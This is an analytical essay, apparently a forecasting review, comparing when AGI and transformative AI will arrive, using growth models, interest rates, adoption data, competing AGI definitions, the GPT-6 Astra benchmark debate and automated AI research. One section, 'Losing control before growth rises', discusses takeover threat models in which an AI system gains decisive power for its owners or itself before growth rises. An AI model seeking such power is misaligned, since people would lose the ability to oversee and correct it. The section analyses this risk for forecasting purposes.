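Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model contains little specific to AI. New ideas in the model improve productivity in fixed proportions across tasks, whereas real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. The model treats all ideas as a single stock, so it can't represent AI that improves AI. It also has no digital workers whose numbers can grow through investment. Fixing any of these limitations would probably produce faster growth in the model. But Coey hasn't built a version with these changes, and he concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than making them work.

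### Physical limits, regulation and demand

Even if AI automated all labour, other limits on growth would remain. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that AI can't create more land or natural resources, and that political and organisational change can also be a weak link. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that land, energy and other inputs might hold growth back, but complain that people who make this argument rarely calculate how much growth the limits would allow. Their complaint is reasonable, because a shortage of land might stop the world economy from becoming a thousand times larger yet still allow it to grow tenfold within a decade.

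Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They expect governments to restrict AI about as well as they have restricted nuclear weapons, which is imperfectly. Large data centres are easy to find, and laws could keep AI out of courtrooms and hospitals unless people supervise it. But governments would give up enormous wealth and military power by holding AI back, and it will become cheaper to train in secret. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country, but smugglers took them abroad anyway and Parliament eventually gave up. A 20-year delay would hardly affect Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion, which is about whether explosive growth happens this century, but it would add 20 years to the gap between AGI and TAI.

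Demand matters because people spend a smaller share of their income on things that become very cheap, unless they want vastly more of them. Jones's slides show that information technology has remained only a few per cent of the American economy since the 1980s, even though the price of computing has collapsed. People may also prefer to get some services from other people. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that those who rely on this objection are not taking seriously the idea of AI that can really replace human workers. A preference for human nurses or musicians would have to cover a lot of spending to prevent explosive growth, but the example of free tasks shows that a tenth of the economy could matter a great deal.

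### Electric motors and the pace of adoption

The most cited evidence for delay comes from American factories. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. Electrification did not noticeably raise manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s, when motors supplied slightly more than half of that power.

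Much of the delay came from factory design. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners first used electricity to turn the same shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build on a single storey, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. But this required new buildings, and few owners wanted to scrap old ones that still worked.

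The wider record gives even less reason to expect a jump in growth. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and computers. Conversable Economist, a blog written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, suggests that all these inventions may have been necessary just to keep growth at 2%, and AI might be the next technology to keep it there. This argument is strong for AI that automates some more work, as each of those inventions did, but much weaker for AI that can replace people at everything, because no earlier technology did that.

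Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect AI to spread slowly, and argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that its transformative effects will take decades. They distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limit: advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slower process of people and organisations learning to use them. Where errors are dangerous, companies need evidence from real use before they can rely on a system, and they can't collect it faster without taking more risk. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made.

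In a companion essay, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no threshold of capability will bring sudden economic effects. If they are right, even a precise date for AGI wouldn't help much in dating TAI. Jones gives self-driving cars as a similar example of delay, since they have taken more than 20 years to develop after a well-known robot race in 2005. But for much of that time the cars weren't reliable enough to replace human drivers, so the example doesn't show how long adoption takes once a machine can do the whole job.

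Software can also spread without the new buildings that factories needed. A company that already hires remote staff could give an AI worker the same accounts, instructions and deadlines. The AI could also help deploy itself, as Sarma and colleagues noted. It might convert old databases, rewrite procedures and train employees. If established companies were slow to change, new ones built around AI could undercut them. That would be harder in medicine or banking, where newcomers need licences.

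The electric motor is therefore a good guide to AI that requires people to redesign their work around it, but less so to AI that can fill an existing job unaided. Most definitions of AGI describe something closer to the second kind, which suggests that the delay in office work would be shorter than four decades. Physical industries would still have to build robots, power stations and factories, and even a highly intelligent AI would need legal permission to prescribe drugs.

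### Transformation by automated science

Transformative AI could also arrive before human-level AGI. In 2021, Karnofsky was mainly concerned with what he called PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", meaning AI that does essentially all the human work of research. It could be one system or many. He thought something narrower than AGI would be enough to make this the most important century in history. He gave AI of this kind more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

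Such a system would not need to teach children, run a restaurant or win an election. It might be easier to build than AGI because researchers can check many scientific results automatically, which gives AI a clear signal to learn from. It could still affect the whole economy through better medicines, materials and machines. In the growth models, new ideas come from research, so a system that excelled only at research could raise growth while people still did most other jobs.

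But research has weak links too. Suppose half of all research tasks are thinking and half are experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of one half between them. If AI makes the thinking free, research output doubles. If laboratories also move the money they spent on thinking into experiments, output rises to four times its original level. With the earlier exponent of 0.32, a permanent fourfold increase in research would eventually raise the level of technology by about 56%, a large benefit, but growth would then return to its old rate. For technology to advance by 20% a year, effective research would have to keep growing by about 77% a year. The number of AI researchers might grow that quickly for a time, since developers can copy them, but the number of experiments and clinical trials probably could not.

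AI research may have fewer physical bottlenecks because many of its experiments run on computers. That is why the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before AI that matches top experts at everything. But automating AI research might not keep TAI ahead of AGI for long, because a system that greatly accelerated the research would probably be used to build AGI. AGI could then arrive before the system's inventions affected wages or output. In that case, TAI would come first only if it is dated from the first system capable of transforming the economy, rather than from the transformation itself.

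### Losing control before growth rises

Some of the most serious effects of AI might appear in growth statistics too late to be useful. Kokotajlo objects to GDP as a metric because people could lose control before growth accelerates. An AI system that was exceptionally good at hacking, persuasion or military strategy could give its owners, or itself, decisive power without first being widely sold. Kokotajlo would rather forecast conditions that affect whether people can still respond, such as how aware they are of the risk and whether smaller accidents give them a warning.

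The weak-link model supports this argument. In the example with an elasticity of one half, making a tenth of all tasks free raises output by only 11%, but an attack that cut the amount done of those tasks by 90% would lower output by 47%. Jones likewise warns that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. Someone could use AI that is superhuman at writing software to attack the financial system long before such AI has made most companies more productive. Someone who doubts that growth will be explosive can therefore still expect AI to be dangerous soon.

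In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds AI powerful enough to take over, somebody will build slightly weaker AI that businesses find extremely valuable. He expected world output to double within four years before it first doubled within one. If he is right, GDP is still worth watching, because its growth would give some warning of the more powerful AI. But this requires companies to put the weaker systems to work before developers build the stronger ones. Slow adoption would therefore make Kokotajlo's scenario more likely, even though it makes the economic optimists' forecasts less likely.

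GDP is also a practical target because statistical agencies publish it regularly, while people may never agree on the day that humans lost control of AI. It is sensible for planning pensions, taxes or public debt, but bad for deciding when safety measures must be ready, because humans could lose control while growth is still 2%.

### What interest rates imply

Investors have reasons to forecast growth, and long-term interest rates contain some information about what they expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this idea in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. Either belief should push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. In a simple version,

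real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction

If impatience is 1%, aversion is 1 and expected growth is 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. With expected growth of 30%, it would be 31%. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, the US government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate below 2%. They concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI, whether beneficial or disastrous, within those 30 years.

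Low interest rates are stronger evidence against near-certainty of explosive growth than against a moderate probability of it. If investors were sure that growth would stay at 2% for 20 years and then be 30% for ten, the 30-year rate would be about 12.3%. If they gave this a 50% chance, the rate would be only 5.1%, and with a 10% chance it would be 3.3%, barely above the ordinary 3%. Bonds are worth most to investors in futures where those investors are relatively poor, so bond prices mainly reflect those futures. A low rate is therefore compatible with a serious minority chance of explosive growth.

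Investors may also be wrong or inattentive. Those who expect TAI can bet on higher rates, but they might have to wait many years for others to agree, and may not have enough money to move the market themselves. Some beliefs about AI would even lower rates. Workers who fear losing their jobs might save more, and so might people who think that only owners of capital will prosper. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term American bond yields typically fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In a simple model, that would mean investors had lowered their expectations of growth, or of extreme outcomes such as extinction or abundance. Yields could also have fallen because people wanted to save more for the reasons above.

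Interest rates are even weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive. The formula depends on consumption growth, so investors who expected AGI within two years but a slow economic response would have little reason to demand higher rates. An investor who accepted Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, with growth of 2.5% in 2075, would hardly change their bond holdings.

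## What deployed systems show about each target

By late 2026 the best AI systems met some published definitions of AGI and fell short of others, so whether AGI has arrived depends mainly on the definition. TAI has not arrived under any definition that requires a visible transformation. Forecasters can check each target against evidence from the systems now in use, although much of that evidence is older than the newest models.

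### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper scores AI systems on ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results and that shapes most modern intelligence tests. Each domain is worth ten points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

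| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, so the score rose by about 12 points a year. At that pace it would reach 100% in early 2029. But none of the gain came from storing long-term memories. A model that scores well can still forget a colleague's name overnight, and the trend in total scores doesn't show when that will change. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year of their paper.

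Hendrycks and colleagues do not seem to have scored any model newer than GPT-5. In August 2026, their website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Their framework is a list of tasks, not an automatic test, so anyone can grade a system by hand, but two graders may disagree.

Critics object mostly to the equal weights. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) points out that a system with 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points, and doubts that a system that cannot retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded much of this, warning that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

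*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the plain average, which treats abilities as perfect substitutes. The weak-link models assume the opposite about tasks in the economy. A geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) illustrates how much the formula can matter, though the paper uses a different one. GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0% because one of its scores is zero, so changing the formula can affect the result more than two years of progress. If GPT-5 scored 10% on memory storage, its geometric mean would rise to about 49%, while its average would rise only from 57% to 58%.

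The definition also doesn't state whether a system may rely on human prompting, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes. A score of 100% represents mastery of every domain, not just a college degree, so many well-educated adults would presumably fail to reach it.

Even a perfect score would not establish when TAI arrives. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and that the score does not directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They leave the economic measurements to others.

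### GPT-6 Astra learns new games

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and much of the debate about whether it is AGI concerns its results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. The benchmark puts an AI agent into unfamiliar games, and the agent must explore to work out the rules and the goal. Early in 2026 the leading models scored about 1% or less.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard test setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on a second setup, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions. The second setup cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the first. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

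Most of the early coverage compared scores from different setups. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet itself compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard setup. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score. OpenAI had already shown in July that the setup matters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its sessions had a large effect.

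ARC Prize says it is "not claiming" that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence to call it AGI was still lacking. The games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, as Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains, and most jobs are not like that. The result is strong evidence that a machine can learn an unfamiliar task quickly, but much weaker evidence that it could learn a job, because Astra loses what it learns in a game when the session ends.

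### Claims that AGI has arrived

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has declared AGI at least three times, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said he thought it already could, and added that the company need not stay that valuable. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he also put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. On 6 September he wrote that AGI had arrived with Astra, this time without defining AGI.

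Gary Marcus, the psychologist and critic of AI companies, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Marcus's complaint about definitions is hard to answer, but his wider case has held up less well. In an October 2025 talk, summarised by R&D World, he argued that the gains from building larger models were already fading. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far and scored eight times as high as its predecessor on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, makes the more durable objection that high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, are not the same as real-world flexibility.

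Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has been more careful than Huang. Before Astra's release he put himself at "70 to 80% there", and described AGI as AI that could do almost any intellectual task a person does with a computer, though still unevenly. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that at the launch he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which can't be tested.

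The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual industry review, contains an "AGI 2027" prediction with no definition of AGI. AI has already met some definitions, so for those the predicted date is too late. Under the AI Futures Project's definition, the prediction has close to even odds, according to the project's latest forecast.

Forrester, a research and consulting firm, published its criteria for AGI in August 2025, a year before Astra. It defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. In the first of four stages, the software still needs close supervision. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* finds that Astra clearly builds tools, having written its own software libraries in the middle of a game, but only just passes on learning and collaborates unreliably. Forrester deserves credit for writing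 the test down in advance, although a definition that allows close supervision is much less demanding than most.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, sets an even lower bar. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he separates generality from the level of intelligence. He considers the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. He and Peter Norvig therefore announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, has used Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself and lacks a creative spark. A machine that did everything a leading AI researcher can do, only faster, would meet many definitions of AGI, but Goertzel does not accept it as AGI.

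Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a list of ten demanding tests. One is to master a new video game within hours, which Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result brings closer. Another is to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. Forrester complains that several of the tests describe superintelligence, and nearly every well-educated adult would fail at least the screenplay test. The economist Basil Halperin judges by this standard that AGI has "absolutely" not arrived. As an informal check, he asked GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to move his old playlists between two music services. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

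| Definition | What it requires | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Doing things the system was not directly trained to do | Meets it, as earlier language models did |
| Forrester, first stage | Learning, collaborating and building tools under close supervision | Barely meets it, in Forrester's own judgment |
| The test Fridman put to Huang | Building a company worth $1 billion, however briefly | Nobody has demonstrated it |
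| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten domains | No score from the team |
| OpenAI charter | Autonomously outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI has not shown it |
| AI Futures Project | Matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Not met, since the project still forecasts it |

Several of these rows record missing tests rather than failures. According to Diario TI, the AGI Society's review of Astra distinguishes the two and concludes that the published evidence doesn't yet support a claim of AGI. Test results are also missing for Google DeepMind's scale. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* reports that the scale's 2025 update still placed AI at the "emerging" level, but Todd was writing before Astra.

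Forecasts of AGI that leave out the definition are therefore close to worthless in late 2026. When every system was far below every threshold, leaving the definition vague did little harm. Now systems from 2023 meet some definitions of AGI, while other definitions may not be met for years.

### The $100 billion clause

Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once depended on the definition of AGI. Its first investment, in 2019, gave it rights to the technology up to but not including AGI, and OpenAI's non-profit board was to decide when AGI had been reached. Kahn, citing The Information, writes that the companies' 2023 agreement defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI reportedly had $13 billion in revenue in 2025, spent $8 billion more than it took in, and did not expect to break even until 2030.

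A profit test of $100 billion sets too low a bar for transformative impact, since that is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Profit is also a poor test of capability. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent, and a brilliant system could earn very little if competitors sold equally good systems at cost.

The contractual test for AGI did not last. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) said OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until an expert panel verified AGI. In February 2026, the two companies said the contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) published new terms, under which the payments run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) read that phrase as the end of the AGI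 clause, and Brockman has since confirmed that AGI no longer triggers anything in the contract.

OpenAI and Microsoft, with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, tried a board's discretion, a profit figure and an expert panel as contractual tests for AGI before settling on a calendar date instead. Forecasting platforms have had similar trouble writing criteria that last. The switch to a date also makes a declaration of AGI weaker evidence. Under the older contracts, OpenAI's claim would have had legal consequences, and Microsoft had good reason to contest it. By September 2026, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without those consequences.

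### Growth, adoption and revenue

METR's briefing on AGI mentions that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has favoured 10% growth in world output as an economic test. The world economy has recently grown by roughly 3% a year and the American economy by 2% to 3%. Meeting Nadella's test would therefore require about three times the world's usual growth, which is still well short of explosive growth.

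Even if economic growth rose, the effect of building data centres could easily be mistaken for a productivity gain from AI. The largest technology companies' capital spending, mostly on data centres, is about 2% of GDP a year, according to Roytburg. That construction counts towards GDP whether or not the finished data centres make anyone more productive.

Bond investors have not reacted as if growth were about to rise sharply. Real interest rates have risen three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of this to spending on data centres. But rates are still far below the roughly 10% he would expect if investors foresaw 10% growth, and they hardly changed when Astra was released.

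Companies are adopting AI steadily but not at a revolutionary pace. The US Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. At that rate, about six points a year, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031. They may get there sooner, because adoption of earlier technologies sped up after a slow start. The count is also crude, because a firm that occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot counts as much as one that has handed its accounting over to AI.

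Wider use of AI does not yet show up reliably in profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of respondents reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. These are managers' own reports, and "any effect" could be tiny, so the contribution to profits may be smaller than the figure suggests. It may grow if the firms that began using agents this year are still paying to set them up.

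Software is where AI should help most, and there the obstacle is visible. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The weak-link formula with an elasticity of one half reproduces this pattern if coding makes up about 36% of the work behind a release:

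1 ÷ (0.36/2.8 + 0.64) ≈ 1.3

On the same assumptions, free coding would raise releases by only 56% unless AI also took over testing, design and decisions about what to build. The example uses the highest estimate for coding and an invented elasticity, so it shows only that the two findings are compatible. The flat downloads suggest that customers' limited use for more software is a further constraint.

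AI companies' revenue is growing far faster than anything else in these data. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) cites unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) cites only one. If both are right, the two companies' combined revenue was about $135 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output. That is tiny for a technology that some of its developers compare with the industrial revolution. But OpenAI's rate has more than tripled from a little over $20 billion in 2025. If the combined figure tripled every year, it would approach a tenth of today's world output within four years. Few companies of this size have grown that fast for so long. Revenue is also not the same as added output, since some of it replaces money that customers used to spend on other software or on staff.

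None of these figures can measure how long the economy takes to respond to AGI. The Census and McKinsey surveys came before Astra, so they record how firms used weaker systems. Small effects could mean that firms are slow to adapt or that the systems were not yet good enough to justify reorganising, and the totals would look the same in either case. Forecasters also disagree about whether the delay has begun. Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI arrived by 2023, which means the economy has already gone three years without transforming. The AI Futures Project holds that AGI has not yet arrived. The only view that is hard to reconcile with the data is that general but unreliable AI is enough to transform the economy within a year or two.

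### AI that does AI research

AI could become transformative by automating research, but growth statistics would be slow to show this, so AI companies' own measurements matter more here. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, it reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

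OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. More than half of the intern's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. For the first time, it also gave other AI models a significant role in supervising the training of its Astra model.

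Independent evidence is more limited and less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. This does not necessarily contradict the companies' figures, because writing code and carrying out a specified task involve only some of the judgment that makes research worth publishing. The study also covered only two papers, and the main model it tested was older than Astra.

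If automation were already transforming AI research, AI should be improving faster. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. If the pace had been twice that trend throughout the period, Astra would have scored about 180. The pace therefore did not double for the whole period, provided a point represents the same amount of improvement at the top of the scale as lower down.

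The index does not rule out a recent speed-up. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed came in the autumn and concerns work inside the company, which reaches the public only when models are released. A doubling that began in the summer would have added just a few points to the index by September. The weak-link model also makes a speed-up of this size plausible. Suppose AI could do 26% of research tasks in unlimited quantity without human labor, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. Output would then rise by a factor of 1.35 if researchers did not move between tasks and by about 1.8 if they moved freely. Work that Claude "leads" under supervision still takes researchers' time, so the true effect should be smaller. No one outside Anthropic can yet check the estimate against a year of results, but a sustained doubling would show in the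 index by late 2027.

Karnofsky's condition about science requires AI to develop a world-transforming technology other than AI itself, so faster AI research alone would not satisfy it. Astra helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, and it set records on tests in biology, chemistry and physics. Neither company's measure of automated research covers the years of experiments and trials that turn such results into a medicine or a material.
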